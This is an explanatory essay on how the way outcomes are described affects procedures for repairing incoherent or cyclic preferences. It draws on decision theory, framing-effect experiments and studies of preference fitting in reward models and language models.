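# How the description of outcomes shapes the repair of incoherent preferences

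## What does it mean to make incoherent preferences coherent?

A person's preferences are incoherent when they break one of the axioms that decision theorists use to define rational choice. The best-known case is a cycle. The essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* describes a diner who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. No ranking of the toppings fits all three preferences, so anyone who wants a ranking must change at least one. A repair procedure is a rule that takes incoherent preferences and returns coherent ones, or a set of coherent candidates.

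Every repair procedure starts from a list of things to rank, and the same options can be listed in many ways. For example, a menu can offer "vegetables" as one item or list onions and mushrooms separately. The question is whether the repaired preferences depend on the choice of list, why they would, and what could prevent it.

### Preferences and their axioms

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "Agent A prefers X to Y". Wanting coffee more than tea is a preference in this sense, but simply wanting coffee is not. Theorists usually take the items compared to be mutually exclusive, so the items must be described carefully. Someone who says they prefer having a dog to having a cat may mean that they would rather have a dog and no cat than a cat and no dog. If they already own a cat, they may mean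 that they would rather have both animals than only the cat. Below, "outcome" means one of the possibilities that preferences rank, distinguished from the others by some description.

Preferences form a ranking if they are complete and transitive. They are complete if, for any two outcomes, the person either prefers one or is indifferent. A diner can probably compare any two dishes on a menu, but may have no answer when asked to choose between the destruction of the pyramids at Giza and the extinction of the giant panda. Such gaps are often harmless. For example, a shopper who knows which of five coats she wants doesn't need to rank the other four.

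Preferences are transitive if, whenever A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, A is at least as good as C. A commuter who prefers the train to the bus and the bus to walking should prefer the train to walking. Cycles violate transitivity, and they arise easily when someone compares different pairs of options on different features. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), a buyer compares one pair of cars on speed, another pair on safety and the remaining pair on beauty.

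The standard argument against cyclic preferences is the money pump. A stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay 10 cents for each swap she likes. She starts with A. A dealer offers her C for A, then B for C, then A for B. She now has A again and 30 cents less, and the dealer can repeat the trades. The argument works only if she will always pay something for the next swap, whatever trades she has already made, and philosophers dispute whether that assumption is fair.

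John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern (1944) added two axioms about lotteries, which are options that yield outcomes with stated probabilities. Continuity requires that, for any bad, middling and good outcome, some lottery between the bad and the good is exactly as attractive as getting the middling one for certain. Many people reject this when the bad outcome is death and the good one is $10, yet they accept a small risk of death when they cross a road to pick up a $10 bill. Independence requires that whatever two lotteries have in common not affect the preference between them. For example, someone who prefers tea to coffee should prefer a coin toss between tea and water to a coin toss between coffee and water.

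Preferences can be incoherent without forming a cycle. In the early 1950s, the French economist Maurice Allais pointed out that people violate independence in a predictable way. Suppose one of a hundred numbered tickets will be drawn. The first option pays $2,400 whichever ticket is drawn. The second pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34, and $2,400 on the rest. Many people choose the first option. If tickets 35 to 100 are then changed to pay nothing under either option, many of the same people switch to the second, even though both options changed in the same way.

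A utility function assigns a number to each outcome. If the numbers only need to rank a finite list of outcomes by preference, such a function exists exactly when the preferences are complete and transitive. Preferences over lotteries make it possible to measure the relative distances between outcomes as well. Suppose a traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam is assigned 0 and Cardiff 1, then Bangkok must be 3/4. The zero point and unit are arbitrary, as with temperature, so assigning 1 to Amsterdam, 4 to Bangkok and 5 to Cardiff would represent the same preferences.

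Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences over lotteries satisfy the four axioms if and only if some utility function u ranks the lotteries in the same order by expected utility, the sum of p × u(outcome) over a lottery's possible outcomes. The theorem takes the set of outcomes as given, and the axioms don't determine whether that set should contain "Cardiff", "Wales" or "a wet week by the sea".

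### Why repair preferences, and how

One reason to make someone's preferences coherent is to help them. In *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences*, niplav imagines an AI assistant working for a gambling addict who cares about money but loses it at the casino because of cyclic preferences. Economists face the same difficulty when they judge policy. In *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare*, Apesteguia and Ballester want to identify which alternatives are good for people whose choices contradict one another.

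Developers of AI systems routinely repair preferences. They commonly train a language model on human comparisons between answers, using a reward model that gives each answer a single score. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* that human comparisons often form cycles, which scores cannot do. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) works through the Condorcet paradox, in which the majority preferences form a cycle even though each annotator's ranking is transitive. Fitting a reward model still produces a single ranking, so it repairs the preferences whether or not the developers intend it to.

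Some researchers doubt that coherence is worth the effort. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that rational agents need not maximize expected utility, and that designers can build AI systems whose preferences are only locally coherent. Methods for repairing incoherent preferences fall into three main families.

Minimal-edit repair keeps as much as possible of what the person said. niplav draws an arrow from each preferred outcome to the less preferred one and looks for the complete ranking that requires adding or deleting the fewest arrows. For the pizza cycle, reversing any one of the three preferences removes the cycle, so three rankings tie. Apesteguia and Ballester apply a similar idea to observed choices. They look for the ranking under which the person passed over the fewest better alternatives, counting frequent choices more heavily.

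Utility fitting assigns numbers to outcomes so that the differences between them match the comparisons as closely as possible. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) does this by least squares, in a method known as HodgeRank. The fitted u minimizes the sum of [u(A) − u(B) − Y(A,B)]² over the compared pairs, where Y(A,B) measures how strongly the data favour A over B. The part of the data that the numbers cannot match is cyclic, and the larger it is, the less the ranking can be trusted. If the three pizza preferences are equally strong, all the toppings get the same number and none of the data is matched. The Bradley-Terry model, the usual reward model for language models, instead sets the probability that a person prefers A to B at σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r is the score and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability.

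Idealization replaces a person's actual preferences with the ones they would have with more information and better reasoning. In the philosopher Richard Arneson's version, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the person must deliberate with "full pertinent information, in a calm mood, while thinking clearly". In an example from the LessWrong Wiki entry *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Fred asks for box A because he wants a diamond, but a helper who knows the diamond is in box B gives him box B. Yudkowsky (2004) proposed an idealization of this kind for humanity as a whole in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. A computer can make minimal edits or fit a utility function from the comparisons alone, but idealization also requires a theory of how the person would change. According to the encyclopedia entry, there is no easy way to work out the result.

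### Ontologies and redescriptions

An ontology is the set of outcomes, properties and distinctions someone uses to describe a situation. For ranking, the choice of outcomes matters most. People can change an ontology in several ways, some more disruptive than others.

Renaming changes only the label of each outcome, as when Cardiff becomes Caerdydd. A procedure that uses only the pattern of comparisons will return the same ranking under the new names, but one that breaks ties alphabetically may return a different ranking.

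Splitting replaces one outcome with several finer ones, such as Italy with Rome and Florence, and merging does the reverse. Merging can hide disagreement. Jiang and colleagues imagine a crowd of gourmets who reach no consensus on hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, and none on caviar, foie gras and truffles, but who almost all prefer the second group to the first. If the foods are merged into "fast food" and "delicacies", the crowd has a clear ranking.

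A cross-cutting redescription draws new boundaries across the old ones. niplav's example starts with preferences over land, air and water animals, then sorts the same animals into mammals, insects, birds and fishes. Half of the land animals are mammals and half are insects, and there are also mammals among the air and water animals. Birds and fishes each fall within a single old outcome, but mammals and insects each combine parts of more than one.

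### The redescribe-and-repair test

There is a simple check for whether a repair depends on the description. Start with some incoherent preferences. Redescribe the outcomes and then repair. Separately, repair first and then redescribe. If the procedure is indifferent to the description, the two routes end in the same place. With P for the preferences, D for the redescription and R for the repair, the condition is

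R(D(P)) = D(R(P)).

Where a repair returns several candidates, the comparison is between the two sets.

niplav defines a close relative of this condition for an agent whose view of what exists changes several times. Such an agent could repair its preferences after every change or wait and repair once at the end, and a procedure is "distributive over ontological shifts" if the timing makes no difference. HodgeRank fails. In niplav's counterexample one option drops out along the way; waiting until the end leaves the agent indifferent between two of the remaining options, and repairing at each step leaves it with a slight preference for one of them. niplav conjectures, without proof, that some other procedure passes.

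The test depends on D, the rule for carrying preferences from one description to the other. Renaming outcomes requires no decision. When an outcome is split, the natural rule is that each part inherits the comparisons of the whole. If the traveller prefers Italy to France, then Rome and Florence both rank above France. This rule doesn't settle the order of Rome and Florence, so a fair comparison ignores it. Merging outcomes is harder. If the traveller prefers Rome to Paris and Paris to Milan, somebody has to decide how Italy compares with France. A redescription that cuts across the original outcomes requires such decisions throughout. When the two routes disagree in these cases, the problem may be the rule for D rather than the repair.

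Disagreement is also not a defect when the new description gives the person new reasons. A traveller who learns that "Italy" meant Milan in August can reasonably rank the options differently. The test applies when the new description adds nothing the person cares about.

### Three ways a description can matter

Descriptions can affect the final ranking through the person's reports, the repair procedure, or the translation between two models of the world. A remedy for one of these effects may not fix the others. A single example can illustrate all three. A traveller who is asked about countries prefers Italy to France, France to Portugal, and Portugal to Italy.

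The preferences people report can change with the wording of the question. Suppose the traveller knew all along that the Italian holiday would be in Rome or Florence and the French one in Paris. When a travel agent asks about cities instead of countries, the traveller picks Paris over both Rome and Florence. The trips on offer are the same, but the preferences have changed before any repair begins. Psychologists have studied such shifts for decades and call them framing effects.

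Now suppose that the reports hold steady. The traveller likes Rome and Florence equally, and each compares with France and Portugal exactly as Italy did. With three countries on the list, reversing any one preference breaks the cycle, so minimal-edit repair returns a three-way tie. Splitting Italy creates two cycles, one through Rome and one through Florence. Both contain the preference for France over Portugal, so reversing that preference breaks both, while any other repair takes at least two reversals. The procedure therefore ranks Portugal first, the Italian cities next and France last. Repairing first and splitting afterwards preserves the three-way tie, and a tie-break could just as well have put Portugal last. The traveller's opinions are the same in both cases, but splitting first makes the procedure count each preference involving Italy twice.

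The translation can matter even when the preferences are already coherent. Suppose the traveller settles on Italy, France and Portugal in that order, with utilities of 3, 1 and 0. The agency then reorganizes its catalogue into "coast" and "mountains". It puts Portugal under coast and France under mountains, and gives each category the average utility of its members, weighted by how much of each country belongs there. If Italy counts as all coast, coast scores 1.5 and mountains score 1. If Italy counts as half and half, coast scores 1 and mountains about 1.67, so the order flips, even though the traveller never expressed a view on how coastal Italy is. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes the same problem in an artificial agent that replaces its model of the world. The agent's original goal may not be well defined in the new terms, and the agent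 cannot plan towards that goal until it resolves this.

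## How much do preferences change when the same outcomes are described differently?

The traveller who preferred Italy to France but Paris to both Rome and Florence is a made-up example. Psychologists have measured real cases of the same kind since the 1970s, and the best known concerns an epidemic.

### The disease problem

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia to imagine a disease expected to kill 600 Americans. Of 152 students, 72% chose a programme that would save 200 people for certain over one with a 1/3 probability of saving all 600 and a 2/3 probability of saving nobody. Another 155 students read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. Only 22% of them chose the programme in which 400 people would die for certain over the one with a 1/3 probability that nobody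 would die and a 2/3 probability that 600 would.

Each student saw one version, so nobody gave contradictory answers. But if the groups were alike, a gap of 50 percentage points means that at least about half the students would have chosen differently if they had seen the other version.

Tversky and Kahneman explained the reversal with prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each further life gained or lost counts for a little less than the one before. Suppose the value of x lives is x^0.88, the exponent they later estimated from choices between gambles. Saving 600 people is then worth about 2.63 times as much as saving 200, so a 1/3 chance of saving 600 is worth only 0.88 times as much as saving 200 for certain, and people choose the certain option. Similarly, 600 deaths are about 1.43 times as bad as 400, so a 2/3 chance of 600 deaths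 is 0.95 times as bad as 400 certain deaths, and people choose the gamble. (The full theory also adjusts the probabilities.) A utility function over the number of survivors cannot produce both choices, because both versions offer the same chances of the same numbers of survivors.

The effect has held up, though it is usually smaller than in 1981. *A Systematic Review of Risky-Choice Framing Effects* (Kühberger, 2023) reports an analysis of more than 40 studies modelled on the disease problem. On average, 63% of people chose the certain option when they read about lives saved, and 41% did when they read about deaths. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues ran the problem with 6,344 participants in 36 samples, most of them in the United States (*Investigating Variation in Replicability*). Kühberger gives their result as d = 0.60, where d is the difference between groups divided by the spread within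 them. That is roughly the difference between 36% and 64% of people choosing an option. A survey of over 100,000 people in 49 countries found an effect of about the same size.

Average framing effects range from d = 0.16 to d = 0.91, depending on the task and the design. Messages that stress the benefits of acting or the disadvantages of not acting, common in health campaigns, show effects of only about 0.10. For moral judgments, McDonald (2021) pooled 146 experiments with 49,564 participants and found d = 0.50 when different people saw the two versions, along with some evidence of publication bias. Kühberger finds no consistent link between thinking style and susceptibility to framing, and skill with numbers makes little difference, so someone collecting preferences to repair can't avoid the problem by recruiting careful respondents.

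### Dividing outcomes and decisions

The two versions of the disease problem describe the same list of outcomes in different words. A change of ontology can also split or merge outcomes, and the 1981 article includes several experiments that do this. In one, Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to consider two decisions together before answering both. In the first decision, 84% preferred a sure gain of $240 to a 25% chance of winning $1,000. In the second, 87% preferred a 75% chance of losing $1,000 to a sure loss of $750. Only 3% chose the less popular option both times. Yet the popular pair adds up to a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760, while the unpopular pair adds up to a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750. When 86 other people chose between these combined gambles, all of them took the better one.

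Dividing a lottery into stages has a similar effect. In one version, players had a 25% chance of reaching a second stage, where they would receive either a sure $30 or an 80% chance of $45. They had to choose before the game began, and 74% chose the sure $30. Other people chose between a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $45, which are the same overall odds and prizes. Only 42% of them chose the $30 option. The two-stage description makes the $30 look certain, although a player has only a 25% chance of reaching the second stage.

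The article also mentions an unpublished study by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein on a vaccine that cuts the risk of a disease from 20% to 10%. People liked the vaccine less when they read that it worked in half of cases than when they read that it gave full protection against one of two equally likely strains of the disease with identical symptoms.

Splitting also affects how much people say something matters. Decision analysts often score an option on several attributes, multiply each score by a weight and add up the results. A traveller choosing a hotel might weigh price, location and comfort. If the analyst replaces comfort with a good bed and a quiet room, the weights of those two attributes should add up to the old weight for comfort. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, tested this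 with three objectives that they spelled out in three, four, five or six attributes. Objectives spelled out in more detail received significantly more weight. This happened under several weighting methods, though somewhat less when subjects judged whole options and the researchers inferred the weights from those judgments.

*Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* offers a simple model of the splitting bias, in which people start by giving every listed attribute the same weight, then adjust towards what they really think, but not far enough. With three attributes, comfort starts at 1/3. Listing comfort as two attributes, the bed and the quiet room, makes four in total, so comfort starts at 1/2. A traveller who thinks comfort deserves 1/3 but adjusts only halfway will then give it 5/12. An analyst who knows how far people tend to adjust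 can run the model backwards to estimate the weights people would have given without the bias.

The size of the bias in any one person is harder to establish. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, reanalyzed data from earlier experiments and showed that averages over large groups tend towards even weights and do not describe individuals. A group can therefore appear to share a bias that many of its members lack. This matters less for someone repairing a crowd's pooled preferences, because the average is what they are working with.

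Judgments of probability also depend on how outcomes are described. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen (2005) found that people who spread probability over a list of possibilities lean towards giving each item an equal share, so dividing one possibility into several raises the total probability they assign to it. Expected utility depends on probabilities as well as utilities, so a person whose utilities stay the same could still rank two gambles differently when the possibilities are divided differently.

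In the Italian holiday example, the traveller's opinions stayed the same and minimal-edit repair counted Italy twice, whereas in these experiments people double count before any repair procedure is applied. A procedure that treats every listed item equally can then add its own bias to theirs.

Environmental economists found a related problem in contingent valuation, which uses surveys to find out what people would pay for goods that have no market price. Daniel Kahneman and Jack Knetsch (1992) found that people offered about as much, on average, for better rescue equipment and trained rescue staff as for a much broader package of environmental services that included them. When people first pledged money for the whole package and then divided it up, they gave far less to rescue equipment and staff. William Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups what they would pay to stop 2,000, 20,000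 or 200,000 migratory birds from dying in oil ponds. The mean answers were $80, $78 and $88. If such answers are prices, a large outcome is worth much less when priced as a whole than when priced in ten separate parts. Kahneman and Knetsch concluded that respondents were paying for the moral satisfaction of contributing to a good cause.

Practitioners of contingent valuation disputed this. Respondents to the bird survey also read what share of the population was at stake, given as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" or "about 2%". Going by the percentages, all three problems were small and similar in size. Richard Carson argued in a 1997 review that in most tests where different groups are given different amounts of a good, people offer more for the larger amount. This counters the charge that people ignore quantity altogether, but it doesn't show whether their offers rise enough. Judging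 that requires a view on how quickly the value of additional birds should fall.

### Do the two descriptions convey the same information?

The dispute over the birds raises the question of whether the two descriptions in each of these experiments told people different things. If they did, different answers are reasonable, and a procedure that makes the answers consistent discards information.

The disease problem is open to this objection because it describes the certain option less completely than the gamble. "200 people will be saved" leaves out the other 400, while the description of the gamble states both possible results. Kühberger reports a 2001 study by James Druckman in which the description of the certain option included both the 200 and the 400, and the framing effect disappeared. In *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly (but Only Partly) From Mismatched Option Descriptions*,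 DeKay and Dou (2024) varied whether the description of each option included its good side, its bad side or both. They could enlarge, remove or reverse the effect by changing how they paired the descriptions. When both options were fully described in both versions, the effect was about half its usual size.

Fewer than a hundred people had seen those complete descriptions. *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Persist When Option Descriptions are Matched and Complete* repeated the experiment with 1,697 people who resembled the US population. The effect persisted among the 477 who saw complete descriptions, so mismatched descriptions explain only part of the classic result. Of the theories the researchers compared, only a new version of the "explicated valence account" explains the whole pattern. It predicts choices from whether the description of each option mentions good results, bad results or both.

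The psychologist David Mandel proposed another difference in meaning. Readers may take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, and "400 people will die" to mean at least 400. If so, the certain option really is better in the first version. Adding the word "exactly" shrank the gap in Mandel's experiment from 32 points to 16, with about 38 people in each condition, but the reduction was not statistically significant. In *Exactly*, Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson (2013) ran the same test with about 98 people in each condition and still found a strong framing effect.

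Logically equivalent descriptions can also convey different information. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, call this information leakage. A measuring cup filled to the middle is both half full and half empty, but speakers are more likely to call it half empty if it used to be full, so a listener who hears "half empty" learns something about the cup's history. In an older experiment, people who played research managers gave a team more money when they read that 30 of its 50 projects had succeeded than when they read that 20 had failed. Sher and McKenzie instead described a strong or a weak team to participants and asked them to report its record to a manager. Participants mentioned successes more often when the team was strong, so a manager who hears about successes has some reason to think well of the team.

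Leakage justifies a framing effect only if speakers choose their words for a reason that bears on the decision. There is good evidence that they do this when they describe percentages of success and failure, or of lean meat and fat. Such evidence is lacking for the disease problem, as McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge, because both programmes are described in terms of lives saved and it isn't clear why that wording should recommend the certain one. An experimenter or a computer program that picks the wording at random leaks no information, but listeners may still respond as if a knowledgeable speaker had chosen it, in which case their stated preferences partly reflect advice that nobody gave.

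A different defence starts from incomplete preferences. Suppose someone judges that one attribute matters between two and three times as much as another, and cannot be more precise. An option that scores 5 on both attributes is then better than one that scores 4 and 6, since the lost unit on the first attribute outweighs the gained unit on the second. But the judgment doesn't determine whether it is better than an option that scores 4 and 7.5, because the gain of 2.5 falls inside the range. If the person's choice between these two options changes with the description, neither choice goes against anything they value. McKenzie and colleagues argue that many framing effects are of this kind.

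In *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, Cailloux and Destercke (2017) cite a study of two programmes for a polluted beach: a full clean-up for $750,000 a year and a partial one for $250,000. Of 104 people who chose directly, 48% took the full clean-up. Another 170 people saw the programmes with one figure missing and filled in the amount that would make the two equally good. Their answers implied a preference for the full clean-up in only 12% of cases. On Cailloux and Destercke's reading, many respondents had no settled preference between the programmes until the form of the question gave them one. A researcher who fits utilities to such answers will still get a definite number for each programme, but that number will depend on which question was asked.

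The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez thinks that some framing effects are rational even when the person knows that both descriptions fit the same act. In Greek tragedy, Agamemnon must decide whether to sacrifice his daughter Iphigenia to the goddess Artemis. He has a strong reason to do it if he sees it as obeying Artemis, and a strong reason not to if he sees it as murdering his daughter. Bermúdez thinks that a rational person facing such a conflict should be able to consider the act under each description in turn and compare the two, and may value the act differently under each.

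The argument is persuasive where each description brings out a reason that the other obscures. As Kühberger notes, it is much weaker for a project described as having either a 70% chance of success or a 30% chance of failure. Bermúdez does not use it to explain the disease problem. The argument also does not settle what Agamemnon should do. A repair procedure that has to return one ranking must still choose between the two views or combine them.

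### What people do when they see the conflict

Kahneman and Tversky believed that people see their own framing effects as errors. They reported that respondents who saw their conflicting answers were typically puzzled and wanted to be consistent, but they published no counts. In a 1993 study by Deborah Frisch, 69% of the people who had shown the effect in one experiment, and 47% in another, agreed that the two versions of the disease problem called for the same answer.

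In one experiment, McKenzie and colleagues asked people to rate ground beef described as "85% lean" and as "15% fat", and 45% gave different ratings. The researchers then showed participants the two descriptions side by side and invited changes. Only 15% changed a rating, mostly to make the two agree. Participants next read an argument for consistency and an argument from information leakage, the idea that the choice of description itself conveys information. After reading both, 2% made a change. Those who had rated the beef differently thought it slightly reasonable to do so, and the arguments barely changed that view.

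The same team asked people to answer both forms of a version of the disease problem, one after the other. About 20% switched between the certain option and the gamble, far fewer than the 1981 gap would suggest, perhaps because people could remember their first answer. Those who switched rated giving different answers to the two forms as fairly reasonable, at 1.3 on a scale from −3 to 3. The analysis includes only the 53% of participants who passed a hard comprehension question, so confusion is an unlikely explanation.

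People seem more willing to correct violations of other axioms. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky reported in 1974 that arguments for and against the independence axiom changed few minds. In *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022), Nielsen and Rehbeck used real money and a more careful design. They showed 110 people, mostly students, diagrams of six rules of rational choice and asked whether they wanted each rule used to choose between lotteries for them. About 85% accepted each rule. To check that people weren't just agreeing with everything, the experimenters also offered the opposite of each rule, which about 10% accepted. The subjects then made 33 lottery choices themselves, and accepting a rule did not make them any more likely to follow it.

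Finally, the subjects saw each conflict between a rule they had accepted and the choices they had made. They could drop the rule, change the choices, or leave everything alone. Across 468 conflicts, they changed their choices to fit the rule in 47% of cases, dropped the rule in 13% and left the conflict standing in 37%. In the few remaining cases they did both, or made a change that didn't resolve the conflict. The results varied widely by rule:

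| Rule | Conflicts | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same choice when the question is repeated | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Same choice when an unchosen option is removed | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Same choice when a shared part of both lotteries is swapped | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
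| Prefer the lottery with better chances at every prize level | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |

The last row is odd, since 90% of subjects had accepted that rule, more than any other. Many may not have understood how it applied to the lotteries in front of them. In an online version with 500 participants, people changed their choices to fit independence in 31% of conflicts, and changed them to fit the opposite of independence at the same rate. Some revisions to fit independence therefore probably reflect a willingness to go along with any rule one has accepted.

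In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalysed the data and ran a new experiment with 451 people on the rule about removing an unchosen option. They again found that people want to follow the axioms, but concluded that people treat violations as mistakes only for that rule and for transitivity. This somewhat supports repairing cycles on a person's behalf, but doesn't show which comparison in the cycle to reverse.

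One could instead find the mistaken answers and discard them before any repair. Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, compared three ways of doing this in experiments with more than 4,000 people. The first checks whether people misunderstood the options, the second measures how confident they are in their choice, and the third tests for the same pattern in a similar task without risk, where it is plainly an error. The methods flagged different choices. Comparison with riskless tasks classified people's reluctance to take small gambles as a mistake, while low confidence pointed to choices that lacked this reluctance. Many people who reported low confidence meant only that the gamble might turn out badly.

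### The preferences of language models

Researchers can ask a language model the same question thousands of times, under as many descriptions as they like. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500 short texts and made them say which they preferred. They put each pair in both orders and sampled repeated answers, which gave a probability that the model prefers x to y. They then fitted a Thurstonian model, in which the utility of each outcome is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², and

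P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ turns a standardized difference into a probability. More capable models had fewer cycles, and the fitted utilities predicted their answers to new pairs better. The utilities also stayed highly correlated when the researchers reworded the question or translated it.

*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), by Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, found much less stability when it tested surveys that measure the cultural values of language models. The models' answers shifted considerably with the format of the question, enough that small choices of method could change the result of an evaluation. The two findings, both about models from 2025 or earlier, are compatible because a fitted utility averages over many answers and can be stable even when individual answers vary.

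The averaging can hide a dependence on presentation. A model that always picks the first option will choose x half the time when both orders are pooled, so it will appear indifferent between x and y in the fitted utilities. A forced choice also gives a model no way to report that it has no preference, so the procedure can't distinguish options the model hasn't ranked against each other from options it ranks equally. Rewording the question is a milder test than redescribing the outcomes. The experiment on attribute weights suggests a harder test, which would replace one of the 500 outcomes with several more specific versions of it, elicit the comparisons again, and check whether the utilities of the other 499 change.

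## Can redescribing the outcomes create or remove an inconsistency?

A framing effect is an inconsistency only if both descriptions refer to the same outcome. Preference cycles and violations of independence also depend on which outcomes count as the same, a question philosophers call the individuation of outcomes. Distinguishing outcomes more finely can remove an inconsistency, so a repair procedure that starts from a coarse list of outcomes may change preferences that had nothing wrong with them.

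### The polite guest

The economist Amartya Sen described a dinner guest who takes the medium slice of cake when the host offers a small, a medium and a large one, but takes the small slice when the host offers only the small and the medium. No ranking of the slices fits both choices, because the first implies that she ranks medium above small and the second implies the reverse. She also violates the contraction condition, under which someone who chooses an option from a menu should still choose it after other options are removed. A procedure that requires a ranking of the slices has to overrule one of her choices.

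The guest is being polite and never takes the largest slice. If the slices are described by rank, she takes the second-largest both times, so a ranking with "second-largest" at the top fits both choices. Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, object that redescriptions like this satisfy the contraction condition only vacuously, because no menu is then part of another and the condition never applies. Their objection holds if the description of each slice includes what it leaves for the other guests, but not if the slices are described by rank. A menu of "second-largest" and "largest" is part of a menu that also has "smallest", so the condition applies and the guest meets it. From the description by rank, we can also predict that she will take the second-largest of four slices.

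In Sen's other example, someone accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but stays at home when the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine. The person learns something about the host from the offer of cocaine. "Tea" does not fully describe the outcome, and the person can reasonably prefer tea with one kind of host to tea with another.

### The Allais choices

Maurice Allais's problem is harder. The version with a $2,400 prize is a scaled-down relative of the one philosophers usually discuss, which offers a sure $1 million or a gamble with what Thoma and Weisberg describe as an extra 1% risk of nothing and a 10% chance at $5 million. With a hundred numbered tickets, the options are:

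| Option | Tickets 1–10 | Ticket 11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, safe | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| First choice, risky | $5 million | nothing | $1 million |
| Second choice, safer | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| Second choice, riskier | $5 million | nothing | nothing |

Allais thought a sensible person could take the safe option in the first choice and the riskier one in the second. According to *The Allais paradox* (Mongin, 2019), Allais meant this as an argument about what is rational, not a finding about how people behave.

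Suppose the outcomes are sums of money, and write u(0), u(1) and u(5) for the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million. Taking the safe option in the first choice requires

u(1) > 0.10 u(5) + 0.89 u(1) + 0.01 u(0).

Subtracting 0.89 u(1) from both sides leaves 0.11 u(1) > 0.10 u(5) + 0.01 u(0). Taking the riskier option in the second choice requires

0.10 u(5) + 0.90 u(0) > 0.11 u(1) + 0.89 u(0).

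Subtracting 0.89 u(0) leaves 0.10 u(5) + 0.01 u(0) > 0.11 u(1), the exact opposite. No utility function over money allows both choices.

We can treat "nothing, after giving up a sure million" as a separate outcome with its own utility, n. It occurs only in the first choice, on ticket 11. The first condition becomes 0.11 u(1) > 0.10 u(5) + 0.01 n. The second is unchanged, and the two no longer conflict.

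The redescription commits the person to a view about how bad the disappointment would be. If getting nothing is ordinarily worth 0, $1 million is worth 1 and $5 million is worth 2, then n, the value of getting nothing in this way, must be below −9. The disappointment would have to be worse than losing nine times the value of $1 million. If $5 million is worth only 1.15, n has to be below −0.5, which is easier to believe. A researcher could ask the person how bad the disappointment would be and compare the answer with the required figure.

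### How unlimited redescription makes every choice coherent

If any difference between two situations may count as a difference between outcomes, no pattern of choice is inconsistent. The argument takes four steps.

1. Record what someone chooses from every menu, however erratic the choices.
2. Add the menu to the description of each outcome. "Onions" becomes "onions when the alternative was pineapple" or "onions when the alternative was mushrooms".
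3. Each outcome now appears on only one menu, so no two choices involve the same outcome and none can conflict.
4. Give whatever the person chose from each menu a utility of 1 and everything else a utility of 0. The person now maximizes utility every time.

Redescribing the three outcomes as six in this way makes the diner's cyclic pizza preferences coherent. The same method makes the stamp collector's preferences coherent, but she still pays 30 cents to end up with the stamp she started with.

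The result is stronger for gambles. *Buchak on risk and rationality III* (Pettigrew 2014) includes in each outcome the act that produced it, so $50 from a safe option is a different outcome from $50 from a risky one. We can then take any ranking of gambles, give each gamble a number that matches its place in the ranking, and use that number as the utility of every outcome of the gamble. Each gamble's expected utility equals its number, whatever probabilities the person assigns, so we can't infer from the person's choices what they want or believe. The philosopher Lara Buchak calls this "belief and desire proliferation".

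A repair procedure that allowed such descriptions would return all preferences unchanged. It also couldn't extend those preferences to new cases, since a choice between two gambles would provide no evidence about a third.

### Which differences should count?

John Broome proposed distinguishing two outcomes if and only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Under this rule, having onions rather than pineapple and having onions rather than mushrooms count as the same outcome, because neither is better than the other, so the cycle returns. Politeness is a good reason to prefer one slice to another, so the guest's preferences need no repair. The rule doesn't settle the Allais choices, because people disagree about whether it is rational to feel worse about getting nothing when a sure million was available.

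A procedure that followed Broome would therefore need a theory of rational preference before it could identify any inconsistency. It could also miss some inconsistencies. James Dreier pointed out that someone may make the Allais choices without caring at all about losing a sure thing. The fact that another person could rationally care about that loss doesn't make this person's choices coherent.

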